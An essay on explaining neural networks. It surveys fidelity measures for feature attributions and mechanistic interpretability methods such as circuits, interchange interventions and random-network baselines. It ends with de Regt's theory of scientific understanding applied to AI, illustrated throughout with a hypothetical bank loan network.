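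Yeh and colleagues show that this happens with well-known methods too. The plain gradient has the lowest infidelity for tiny changes to single features, and occlusion has the lowest when we remove one feature at a time. For a particular way of choosing sets of features to remove, the best method is the Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which one could add the features. The researchers' choice of changes therefore determines, in effect, which method does best.

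These conflicts need not be frequent. DeYoung and colleagues compared three ways of scoring words, along with random scores, on their seven datasets. The first used plain gradients. The second used a network's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to a later step of the computation. The third, LIME, fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the text. LIME scored best on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness on six datasets, and gradients scored best on both on the other. But these scores are averages over many texts, so someone who wants to know why a model made one decision can still face the conflict in the table.

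The same results from DeYoung and colleagues show that a more plausible explanation can be less faithful. On five of the seven datasets, attention agreed more closely than LIME with the words and sentences that people had marked, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness on all seven. For film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores.

### Inputs with pieces missing

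All these measures require removing something from an input, which can produce inputs unlike any in the model's training data. Suppose the bank's auditor blanks out the postcode to find out how much it matters. If every application in the training data had a postcode, she may learn more about how the network handles blanks than about how it handles postcodes.

Sara Hooker and colleagues tried to solve this problem in 2019 with a procedure called ROAR. They deleted the features that an explanation ranked highest, retrained the network on the altered data, and measured how much worse it performed. Because the retrained network was trained on data with these gaps, a fall in performance is more likely to reflect the lost information. But the retrained network is different from the one being explained, and it may have learned to rely on other features.

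*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises the methods that followed. The shape of a deleted area can itself reveal the answer, as a dog-shaped hole would, so a method called ROAD fills the gap with estimated values. ROAD also avoids retraining the model. Two more recent methods, F-Fidelity and GOAR, also try to make the measurements less sensitive to unnatural inputs. The paper's own method generates a new version of the input with the content removed and compares the effect with that of deleting the same amount at random.

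Filling a gap realistically causes another problem, which *Back to the Baseline* (2025) illustrates with a network that identifies wolves by the snow behind them. If a generative program replaces the snow with whatever best suits the picture, it will probably add more snow. The network's answer then won't change, so the measure will wrongly score the snow as unimportant. A good filler has to remove the information without making the picture unnatural, and these aims conflict. The paper also found that networks confidently recognised objects in most of the heavily altered images it tested, so an image that looks empty to us may not be neutral for the network.

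### Measurement error, or different questions?

Measures of fidelity often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a finding by Richard Tomsett and colleagues that several popular measures correlate only weakly, and that the method ranked highest on one measure often ranks last on another. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two measures of whether explanations in ordinary language are faithful disagreed on about 48% of cases in a question-answering dataset, averaged over four language models. In about two thirds of these cases, the explanation passed the first measure and failed the second. The rest went the other way, so the disagreement can't be entirely due to one measure being stricter.

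One response is to treat the disagreement between measures as measurement error. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) takes this approach to explanations of satellite and aerial images. It tested one measure that removes parts of an image in order of importance, and found that its reliability depended on how it removed them. The measure scored 0.75 for reliability when it removed the least important parts first and filled the gaps with the average value, but 0.58 when it removed the most important parts first and filled the gaps with a uniform value. The suggested reason is that some fillers produce more unnatural images. If this is the main source of disagreement, better procedures should bring the measures closer together.

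*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to a different source. It describes each measure by three choices.

- The comparisons are the altered inputs on which we run the model. For sufficiency there is just one, the text with only the selected words.
- The assessment rule determines which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour. For comprehensiveness it is a fall in the score, and for infidelity it is a small difference between the predicted and actual fall.
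- The aggregation combines the results into one number. Most measures take an average, but one calculates the correlation between the attributions and the changes in the score.

Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight published measures in this way. They also use a single model with four features to prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict. Of the three attributions they compare, the one with an infidelity of 0, the best possible score, ranks last on the other two measures.

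They conclude that fidelity is incompletely specified. Everyone who uses these measures agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model's behaviour, but we can check accuracy only once we know what someone is claiming. If an engineer highlights the word *a*, she might mean that *a* is enough for a high score, or that the score depends on *a*. In the worked example, *a* is enough for a high score but the score doesn't depend on it, so she is right only if she meant the first.

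A defender of the measurement-error view could reply that sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both rough signs of something deeper, such as how much the model really used each word. Two rough signs of the same thing can have different formulas, so Shanklin and colleagues need to do more than show that the formulas define different quantities. But the defender would then have to say what the deeper thing is. In the worked example, we know the score for every combination of words, without any noise, so there is nothing more to discover about the model's behaviour, yet the measures still disagree. Better procedures can't resolve that disagreement, although they may well resolve others, such as those caused by a bad choice of filler. Shanklin and colleagues allow that some choices, including what to put in place of a removed feature, could fall on either side of this distinction.

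*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several measures and reporting where they differ. That is sensible whether the measures are noisy readings of the same quantity or measure different things, but averaging the results makes sense only in the first case. In the second, we have to decide which of those things we want to measure.

Shanklin and colleagues illustrate this with credit refusals in the United States, where the law requires lenders to tell refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. Official guidance requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but does not prescribe one method for choosing them. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a method based on Shapley values. It compares the applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve, divides the difference in their scores among factors such as credit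 history, and names the factors with the largest shares.

The bank has to choose a reference profile. The researchers' illustration uses a strong one, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor, but Shanklin and colleagues argue for one that only just qualifies. The notice should explain why the bank refused this applicant instead of accepting her, and help her see where she fell short. One method in the official guidance also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. In this case, the purpose of the notice gives the bank a reason to prefer one measure over another.

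The purpose helps less when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The bank's method splits the 4 equally, giving each interacting factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice would. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

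This suggests ranking factors by what would happen if the applicant corrected each one alone. But that rule fails when either of two factors alone is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice, just as the score for the review doesn't fall when we delete *a*. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat interactions. A lender can use their framework to see which choices it needs to defend, but it still has to make some of those choices itself.

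The agreement they find about what accuracy means also depends partly on which measures they consider. Their framework allows only measures based on the model's scores on different inputs. If two networks computed their scores differently but agreed on the score for every possible applicant, an explanation would get the same result on each of the eight measures whichever network it was about. Someone who thinks an explanation must be true of the internal computation would reject that standard and want tests that change the network's internal states as well as its inputs.

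## Understanding as knowing the mechanism inside

Explanation B, which cites the postcodes, is true of both the network that uses a stored list and the one that does arithmetic on the digits. On the mechanistic view, someone who knows only explanation B doesn't understand either network. She also has to know which parts do what, and how their organisation produces the behaviour.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the mechanisms inside trained networks by taking the networks apart. The philosophers Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that these researchers should work as biologists do. The parts of a network take on specialised roles during training, without anyone assigning them. Researchers can divide a behaviour into smaller functions, find the part that performs each one, and put the parts back together to check whether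 they produce the behaviour.

Kästner and Crook's main argument is that if we know how a network's parts work together, we can often work out how it will respond to unfamiliar inputs. An airport that uses a network to scan for weapons, for example, needs to know how the network will respond to bags unlike any the developers tried, and there are far too many possible bags to test. Local explanations, which each cover a single output, aren't enough to predict those responses, however many we collect.

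One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary testing had given no reason to expect this. A saliency map could have highlighted the label, but not explained why CLIP relied on it rather than the fruit. Researchers then found units deep in the network that respond to both images and written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar mistakes easy to predict.

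The units inside CLIP give a reason to expect the same mistake with labels nobody has tried. Someone who had seen a few mislabelled objects could have made the same predictions without looking inside the model, but she would have been extrapolating from those few cases.

Kästner and Crook's most detailed example is Chris Olah and colleagues' work on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's team found a circuit, a group of connected units, that detects curves and spans five early layers with about 50,000 parameters. The team generated images that activated each unit as strongly as possible, sorted the units into families, and traced the connections back to the input. Early units detect simple edges, later units combine these into lines and slight curves, and even later units combine those into full curves.

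The units might instead have been detecting particular curved objects, so the team tested them with artificial curves in different colours and fills, and the units still responded. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following the explanation, and it responded to the same images in much the same way as the original. This is strong evidence, because a circuit built from an explanation that left out something essential probably wouldn't have worked. But it concerns one function in the early layers, and doesn't explain why InceptionV1 classifies a particular picture as a dog.

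Kästner and Crook argue that researchers can understand a network without examining every parameter, because patterns recur within it and a fairly abstract description is often enough. Nobody could examine every parameter of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, because it has 175 billion of them. Kästner and Crook admit that the work is still slow and expensive, and may be worthwhile only where mistakes would be serious.

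### Four conditions

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four conditions an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic.

- Model-level: it explains the network itself, not the larger system around it. A chatbot also includes a procedure for choosing words from the network's probabilities, and perhaps a search tool. An explanation based on the reasoning that a chatbot writes out is about the whole system.
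- Ontic: it refers only to things that exist. Suppose someone says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. Each step causes the next, but there is no aether. Similarly, a feature that someone cites in explaining a network has to be a real part of the computation, and not just a convenient way to summarise it.
- Causal-mechanistic: it follows the causes from beginning to end without gaps. "The rod expanded because all metals expand when heated" cites a law. The mechanism is that heat makes the atoms vibrate more, which increases the average space between them. Citing a correlation or a purpose isn't enough either.
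- Falsifiable: some possible result would show that it is wrong. The claim that a group of units "helps the network to think" would fail, unless its author said what should happen when we switch the units off.

An explanation can meet all four conditions and still be wrong, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi also need a measure of accuracy. The fidelity measures in the previous section mostly compare outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioural faithfulness, and they want explanatory faithfulness, which also covers the steps in between. An explanation is faithful in this sense to the extent that the state **s**ᵢ it implies for layer *i* is close to the network's actual state **x**ᵢ, at every layer and over a chosen range of inputs. An explanation that describes a stored list would fail this test on the network that does arithmetic.

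A complete record of the computation would pass perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that such a record always exists and amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output, but they don't think it is usually a good explanation, because it is long and unilluminating. They want a much shorter one, stated in terms of the features the network has learned. A mechanist can therefore reject explanation C, the printout of every weight, although nothing in it is false. She must then decide how much to leave out, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this depends on what the explanation is for.

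### Swapping one hidden state for another

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think one of its hidden states (the values of a group of units partway through) stores the sum of the first two. We could train a small program, called a probe, to read that sum from the hidden state. If the probe succeeds, the state carries the information, but the rest of the network may not use it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, say that a state represents something only if it carries the information, the network uses it, and putting in the wrong information makes the network go wrong in a predictable way.

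An interchange intervention is a way to do this.

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 4). The output is 7.
2. Run it on (5, 3, 6) and record the hidden state. If the hypothesis is right, this state stores 8.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 4) again, but replace the hidden state with the recorded one and let the rest of the computation continue.
4. Check the output. The hypothesis predicts 8 + 4 = 12.

The answer 12 is wrong for both sets of inputs, so the network is unlikely to produce it by accident. If the state stored only the first number, the output would be 5 + 2 + 4 = 11. If it stored only the second, the output would be 1 + 3 + 4 = 8. If the network didn't use the state at all, the output would still be 7.

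Researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs and report how often the output matches the prediction, a measure called interchange-intervention accuracy. The test is based on causal abstraction, a theory that Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed for neural networks. In this theory, a simple algorithm correctly describes a network if we can match each of the algorithm's variables to some part of the network, so that changing the variable and changing that part have corresponding effects.

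Even perfect accuracy does not show that the network has already added the numbers when it produces the hidden state. It might store 5 and 3 there separately and add them later, and inserting that state would still give 12. The hypothesis would still be true in one sense, since the two numbers affect the output only through their sum. To tell the two cases apart, an engineer could check whether the inputs 2 and 6 produce the same hidden state as 5 and 3.

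### A machine whose design we know

We can't easily tell whether methods from biology reveal how a network works, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2016), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording therefore tried methods from neuroscience on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely and that was used in early home computers and game consoles. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

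Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time from a simulated processor running three video games, as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of a brain. Some transistors were necessary for one game, such as Donkey Kong, but not the other two. This doesn't mean they were specialized for that game, because each transistor does a small, general job, such as helping to add two digits, and removing it stops any game that needs that job done.

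Other methods had similar results. The activity of some transistors was closely related to the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although their function had no direct connection with brightness. A statistical method for finding patterns across all the transistors detected real signals, including the processor's clock. But the methods did not reveal the organisation an engineer would describe, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form larger units such as adders, and those units carry out a program's instructions.

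Kästner and Crook consider a related objection, that biology is a poor guide because neuroscientists still don't understand the brain. They reply that artificial networks are easier to study because we know their architecture, training data and weights, can run any experiment on them precisely, and can build them to be easier to investigate. But Jonas and Kording also had complete access to their processor and could run any experiment they liked, so access can't be enough to understand a system.

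Kästner and Crook could better reply that the methods should be combined. They complain that existing work on explaining AI applies one tool at a time and leaves the results unconnected, which is largely what happened in the processor study. Removing a transistor shows that a game depends on it, but not what the transistor does, so a list of the transistors Donkey Kong needs isn't enough to build a processor. Olah's team, by contrast, proposed a function for each stage of the curve circuit, tested rival hypotheses, and built a working copy. The processor study is therefore a good reason to distrust evidence from removing parts, but it doesn't show that mechanisms can't be understood, since engineers understand the processor's.

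### More than one mechanism

If several incompatible mechanisms fit the evidence about a network equally well, we can't claim to have found the one it uses. Statisticians would say that the mechanism isn't identifiable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines this for explanations of networks. Let *q* be a question about the network, such as what it would output if we switched off a certain unit. Let *a*(*q*) be the true answer, *e*(*q*) the answer that explanation *e* gives, and *D* a measure of the difference between them. The error of the explanation is

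*L*(*e*) = 𝔼_q[*D*(*a*(*q*), *e*(*q*))],

where 𝔼_q is the average over the questions we choose to ask. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest error.

The same paper gives a small example, adapted here to the bank. Suppose two hidden units, *a* and *b*, each switch on when an applicant has a listed postcode, and the network refuses anyone for whom at least one of them is on. One researcher says that unit *a* is responsible for refusals, another says unit *b*, and a third says both. To test each explanation, we switch off any unit it leaves out.

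| | Listed postcode | Unlisted postcode | Unlisted, *a* forced on | Unlisted, *b* forced on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| Explanation: *a* only | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| Explanation: *b* only | Refuse | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| Explanation: both | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |

All three explanations fit the first two columns perfectly. We can't pick one by preferring the simplest, because *a* alone and *b* alone are equally simple. We can tell them apart by forcing one unit on for an applicant with an unlisted postcode. This is an interchange intervention, because it has the same effect as copying the unit's value from an applicant with a listed postcode. Only the third explanation predicts all the results.

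A mechanist can reply that researchers should do more experiments. If some explanation fits perfectly, another experiment can rule out rivals but can't restore any already ruled out. But in this example we knew which experiments to do. In a large network, a second pathway may take over only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions would reveal it.

*The Dead Salmons* also reports a study by Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025), who searched exhaustively for explanations of very small networks. They found many incompatible explanations, both when they looked for a circuit and then interpreted it and when they started with an algorithm and looked for a part of the network that matched it. Many circuits remained even when they kept only those that reproduced the network's behaviour and had no unnecessary parts. The networks were small enough to search completely,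 so the researchers can't have missed the right explanation through an incomplete search.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that each network has one underlying explanation. They adapt Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. In their version, it would be a remarkable coincidence if an explanation correctly predicted a network's internal states at every layer, including when researchers intervene, but the network worked quite differently.

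This is a good reason to think such an explanation is roughly right, but a weaker reason to think it is unique. In the bank example, the explanation that cites only *a* predicts every refusal because *a* is enough to cause one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can reject it because it implies that *b* is off when *b* is on. But an explanation that has to match every unit is close to the complete record that they found unilluminating. If it leaves some units out, we need a reason to leave out those and not others, and the explanation's purpose may not give us one.

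*The Dead Salmons* takes the more pragmatic position that a network has no single correct explanation, and that researchers should choose questions that suit their purpose and report all the explanations that fit. Its argument doesn't require mechanists to give up the idea of a true mechanism, but anyone who wants to find it needs evidence that singles it out.

### Mappings that do the work

Another problem with causal abstraction is that researchers have to choose how to match an algorithm's variables to the parts of a network. Suppose the hidden state in the adding network only holds a copy of the three inputs, and the network adds them afterwards. We can also describe this state by the first number, the sum of the first two, and the third number. This loses no information, since subtracting the first number from the sum gives the second.

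In the run on (1, 2, 4), we replace the sum, which is 3, with the 8 from the other run. The first number is still 1, so the second has to become 7. The state is now (1, 7, 4), and the output is 12, as the hypothesis predicts. The prediction will also be correct for any other pair of inputs. But the network hadn't added anything by this stage. The sum came from how we described the state. With a different description, the hypothesis that the state stores the sum of the last two numbers would also pass every test.

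In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, we can match any network to any algorithm if the mapping between them can be as complicated as we like. We therefore learn nothing about the network from a successful match unless we limit the mapping.

An obvious limit is to match each variable to a single unit. This gives the right result in the example, because swapping any one of the three stored numbers gives 11, 8 or 9, not 12. However, networks often spread one piece of information over many units, so this limit would also reject some true hypotheses. Many researchers allow only linear mappings, which can combine units by weighting and adding their values. But the misleading mapping in the example was linear, and a network might store some things in a form that no linear mapping can find.

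A mechanist therefore needs some prior idea of how networks store information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this and argue that no method of interpretation is free of theory. For example, sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating a network's activity into features, rely on the assumptions that features combine linearly and that only a few are active at once. These assumptions may well be correct, but a successful interchange intervention is informative only to the extent that we have reason to believe them.

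### Structure in random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity seemed related to the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had made so many comparisons that some were bound to look significant by chance, and they wanted to show their colleagues what happens when nobody corrects for this.

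*The Dead Salmons*, which takes its title from this study, reports that many methods for explaining networks also find something in a network that has learned nothing. Besides the saliency maps that Adebayo and colleagues tested, it cites studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

The paper's own experiments use probes. One set tried to tell from the hidden states of BERT, a language model, whether a film review was positive or negative. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing. The researchers then gave the same architecture random weights 100 times and trained new probes on each version. If *k* of these *B* random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the probability of such a result by chance is estimated as

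*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

By this test, the trained network was not significantly better than the random ones at any layer, although its later layers came closer. When the probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers of the trained network were significantly better.

The probes found real information, but it was already in the input rather than produced by anything the network had learned. A language model begins by turning each word into a list of numbers, and much of the information about the word survives when these numbers pass through random layers. Comparing a trained network with versions that have random layers can also support a claim about the trained network. Probes on another language model, Pythia, estimated where places are on a map from their names. The names alone allowed fairly good estimates, but by the final layers, probes on the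 trained network did clearly better than probes on versions with random layers.

Mechanists can reasonably reply that they intervene on networks because they never thought probes were enough. But Sutter's and Méloux's results show that interventions can mislead too. The comparison with random networks is easy to run, and mechanists have no reason to refuse it, but it is only a first step. Two incompatible explanations could both do much better on the trained network than on any random one.

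### Understanding a network through its training

In *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording doubt that anyone could give a short account of how a trained network works. A program of fewer than 100 lines can train a network to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights, which contain what it has learned about how those objects look. They doubt that so much detail can be compressed. They suggest that we can understand the network better through its training objective, its architecture, and the learning rule that adjusted its weights instead. They think we may understand brains better this way too.

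Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory of this kind, which they call learning mechanics, is taking shape. They say it must also cover the training data. They want to predict overall quantities, such as how quickly the error falls, from mathematical laws, much as a physicist describes a gas without following each molecule.

One example concerns the learning rate η, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Suppose there is only one weight, *w*, and the error is *kw*²/2, where *k* measures how sharply the error curves. Each step changes *w* to (1 − η*k*)*w*. If *k* is greater than 2/η, the weight overshoots zero and lands farther from it with each step, so training becomes unstable. In real networks, the sharpest curvature often rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and stays near that value. Researchers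 can now explain much of why it stays there, but not yet why it rises in realistic networks.

The theory also has practical uses. The best learning rate usually changes as a network gets wider, so engineers would have to search for it again on each large, expensive model. Theorists worked out how to scale a network's settings so that the best rate stays nearly constant, which lets engineers find it on a small network and use it on a large one.

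These results help explain why networks in general train as they do, but not how the bank's network works. Two networks with the same objective, architecture, learning rule and data could start from different random weights, and one might learn a list of postcodes while the other learned the arithmetic. The difference would matter to an engineer who wanted to remove one postcode without affecting the rest, though Lillicrap and Kording could reply that it doesn't matter for most purposes.

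Differences between networks may turn out to be small. Simon and colleagues describe evidence that different networks often represent things in similar ways, and increasingly so as they get larger and better. If so, a theory of training might predict which mechanisms a network will learn, and Kästner and Crook could be right to hope that discoveries about one network will carry over to others. But Simon and colleagues also note that how similar the networks appear depends heavily on how researchers compare them.

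Simon and colleagues expect their approach, learning mechanics, and mechanistic interpretability to need each other, and they compare the first to physics and the second to biology. Interpretability researchers discover things in trained networks that a theory of training should explain. Such a theory could in turn show when those researchers' assumptions hold, such as the assumption that networks store features linearly. Knowing this would help to decide which mappings to allow in causal abstraction.

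Some sceptics object that people have been looking for a theory of deep learning for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent, and that major sciences have usually taken that long to develop. They admit that a theory of large language models is still far off. They also think a useful theory has to leave out detail to give insight, and they compare one that describes everything in a network to a map as big as the world. How much a theory should leave out depends partly on what its users can do with it.

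## De Regt's account: understanding through intelligible theories

Henk de Regt argues that understanding something depends partly on the skills of the people who use a theory of it. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) sets out the main idea, and de Regt expanded it in his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017).

In the book, de Regt imagines an oracle that makes the same correct predictions as a physical theory. Scientists wouldn't be satisfied with it, because they also want to see how the predictions come about. *Understanding Physics* (Hubert, 2021) quotes de Regt's conclusion that the theory itself must not be "merely another black box". A neural network that predicts a disease correctly in a way nobody can follow is much like the oracle.

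De Regt holds that we understand a phenomenon scientifically if and only if it has an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory, fits what we observe (empirical adequacy) and doesn't contradict itself (internal consistency). Khalifa, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that de Regt treats the last two as values that scientists may rank and apply differently, though every scientific explanation must have both to some degree.

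Intelligibility is the value that scientists attach to the qualities of a theory that help them use it, mainly to build explanatory models. These qualities may include simplicity, familiarity, or being easy to picture. De Regt and Dieks also include causation and unification, which Peter Lipton compared as rival views of what understanding is, because each can make a theory easier to use.

De Regt offers one criterion of intelligibility, CIT1. A theory T, in at least one of its representations, is intelligible for scientists in a context C if they "can recognise qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". The subscript allows for other criteria, though he doesn't give any.

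### Heating a closed vessel

According to the kinetic theory, a gas consists of molecules that fly about and hit the walls of their container. The pressure is the combined effect of these hits, and the temperature depends on the molecules' average energy of motion. If we heat a closed container of gas, the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. Anyone who has learned the theory can see this without calculating.

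The exact calculation adds the amount. Suppose a molecule of mass *m* bounces at speed *v* between two walls a distance *L* apart. Each hit on one wall transfers a momentum of 2*mv*, and the molecule returns to that wall after a time of 2*L*/*v*. The average force is therefore

2*mv* ÷ (2*L*/*v*) = *mv*²/*L*.

Faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often, and each effect contributes one factor of *v* to the pressure. The absolute temperature is proportional to the average of *v*², so heating the gas from 300 to 360 kelvin raises the pressure by 20%. Ducheyne explains in *Understanding (in) Newton's Argument for Universal Gravitation* that De Regt and Dieks think the rough grasp comes first and guides the calculation.

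We can also get the 20% from the gas law, *pV* = *nRT*, where *p* is the pressure, *V* the volume, *n* the amount of gas, *R* a constant and *T* the temperature. The law doesn't mention molecules, but we can still see from it that *p* must rise with *T* if nothing else changes, so it seems to satisfy CIT1 too. Lawler, in *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, objects that CIT1 commits de Regt to the view that citing a correlation can give us understanding. Zhao and Wang, in *Experiments and Phenomenological Laws in Scientific Understanding*, have the opposite complaint. They think experiments, and laws that only describe a regularity, can give explanatory understanding, and that de Regt is wrong to insist on a theory.

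The kinetic theory lets its users predict more than the gas law does. Suppose we push a piston quickly into an insulated cylinder of gas. Molecules bounce off the advancing piston faster than they arrived, so the gas gets hotter. The gas law doesn't predict this, because it allows the smaller volume to go with a higher pressure, a lower temperature or both. So de Regt could accept that the law gives some understanding and still say that the theory gives more. But Lawler points out that de Regt's definitions don't provide for degrees of understanding, although de Regt says that understanding comes in degrees.

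### Skill and context

Someone can know a theory without knowing how to use it. According to Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, but as Ducheyne notes, very little follows from this until someone supplies a model of a particular system. To apply the law to a pendulum, a physicist usually ignores the air and the weight of the string, and considers only small swings, for which the mathematics is much easier. These simplifications aren't part of the law, and she learns to make them by working through problems.

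Scientists with different training also find different qualities useful. Lord Kelvin thought that the test of understanding something in physics is whether we can make a mechanical model of it, and many nineteenth-century physicists worked this way. Quantum theory later dealt with phenomena that nobody could model mechanically. De Regt concludes that no single quality, such as being easy to picture, makes theories intelligible in every period.

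He and Dieks deny that this makes intelligibility merely subjective. Scientists acquire their skills and standards from a community, which also judges how well they have learned them. We can add that whether a group can foresee a theory's consequences is a matter of fact, even if the answer differs from group to group, just as it is a matter of fact who can read Dutch.

### Newton and Huygens

Ducheyne tests the account on the reception of Newton's theory of gravitation. Many of Newton's contemporaries, including the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens, expected a physical explanation to describe bodies pushing on one another. Newton explained the planets' orbits by a force whose cause he didn't know. He defended this by comparing it to understanding how a clock's wheels depend on one another without knowing why the weight that drives them is heavy.

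Ducheyne argues that Newton and Huygens could understand each other's positions, qualitatively and in mathematical detail, although they disagreed about what a proper explanation is. He concludes that the criterion of intelligibility is too strong, because it makes understanding depend on having the right combination of skills and preferred qualities.

De Regt can reply that CIT1 states only a sufficient condition, so someone who fails to meet it may still find a theory intelligible. He also told Ducheyne privately that the criterion covers only the first step in understanding a theory.

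CIT1 seems to fit the case quite well. If Huygens could foresee what Newton's theory implied about the planets, then by CIT1 the theory was intelligible to him, whatever he thought of forces that act at a distance. The case is more of a problem for de Regt's historical claim that people in the seventeenth century generally regarded only contact between bodies as intelligible. He needs to distinguish a theory people can't use from one they can use but refuse to accept as an explanation.

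### Does skill add anything to knowledge?

Khalifa argued in *Inaugurating Understanding or Repackaging Explanation?* (2012) that philosophers could replace de Regt's account with older ideas about explanation and lose nothing. On his view, a person understands why something happened if she knows that it happened, that the facts cited in the explanation are true, and how the explanation connects the two. He later clarified that he had argued only that de Regt gave no reason to add skills to this knowledge, not that skills play no role.

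De Regt replies that a student may know that carbon dioxide causes global warming and still not understand why the planet is warming. This example isn't decisive, since she may not have learned how the greenhouse effect works. De Regt and Anna Höhl give a better one in their review of Khalifa's 2017 book. A student believes her professor's explanation of an electric circuit but has no idea what would happen if someone replaced one of its lights with a resistor. Khalifa holds that nobody can believe an explanation without being able to answer some questions of this kind, because that ability is part of having the concept of an explanation. De Regt and Höhl think this student is a counterexample.

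They also disagree about a case from particle physics. James Bjorken found mathematical laws for how particles scatter, and Richard Feynman then explained the laws by proposing that the particles contain smaller parts, which physicists later identified as quarks. Feynman's proposal gave physicists something to picture and reason with. Khalifa thinks such pictures mattered only because they helped physicists compare and test explanations. De Regt and Höhl reply that this doesn't adequately account for the physicists who complained that nobody understood what Bjorken's laws meant.

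Khalifa could say that the circuit student just needs to know more facts, including what each component does. But the circuit can be changed in far too many ways for her to learn every result, so at some point she has to work out an answer nobody has told her. It may not matter much whether we call that ability part of her knowledge or something extra, but it does matter whether we test her by asking her to repeat the explanation or by giving her a circuit she hasn't seen.

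The two philosophers' positions have since come closer. In *Should friends and frenemies of understanding be friends?* (2022), Khalifa considers combining them. He says de Regt's account improves his own view of how scientists come up with explanations worth considering, and his own account improves de Regt's view of how scientists choose between those explanations.

### Is the account too permissive?

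If groups can have different standards of intelligibility, one group might find a worthless theory intelligible and claim to understand the world with it. De Regt answers that understanding also requires an explanation that fits the evidence. He rules out intelligent design, the view that a designer produced living things, because nobody can use its principles to construct specific explanations that fit the facts.

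In his review, Khalifa questions whether this is enough. De Regt accepts that psychology and sociology provide understanding although their principles are also rather loose, and Khalifa doesn't find it obvious that these principles do better than those of intelligent design. He also worries that just-so stories, which people make up to fit facts they already know, may be easy to use, consistent and in agreement with the evidence. De Regt even accepts that in some contexts the length of a flagpole's shadow explains the flagpole's height, a standard example of wrongly explaining a cause by its effect.

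Trout accuses de Regt of ignoring the difference between genuine and counterfeit understanding. Trout holds that genuine understanding requires an explanation that is at least approximately correct, whereas de Regt (2015) argues in *Scientific understanding* that the crucial condition is intelligibility rather than truth. De Regt can still exclude many counterfeits by asking people to apply their theory to new cases, since a story made up to fit old facts often gives no guidance about new ones.

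Hubert has a different complaint. A physicist may have a perfect feel for the consequences of quantum mechanics, as textbooks present it, and still not know what quantum systems are made of. De Regt would say she understands the phenomena, but Hubert would say she lacks a deeper understanding of them. He accepts that quantum mechanics, unlike the oracle, gives her steps and concepts to reason with, but he thinks she also needs a description of the parts that produce the phenomena. Mechanists make a similar complaint about someone who knows which postcodes the bank's network refuses but not how it recognises them.

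### From physics to AI models

To apply the account to AI, we have to decide what takes the place of the theory. The loan example suggests the following.

| Role | The closed vessel | The bank's network |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon | The pressure rises when we heat the gas | The network refuses some applicants and accepts others |
| Theory | The kinetic theory | A general description of the network that people can reason with, such as explanation B |
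| Explanation | Faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often | This applicant lives at a listed postcode |
| Empirical adequacy | Agreement with measured pressures | Agreement with the network's decisions, or fidelity |
| Users | Physicists | Engineers, auditors or applicants |

The users are normally people, though de Regt has also discussed understanding in machines, on the podcast Brain Inspired.

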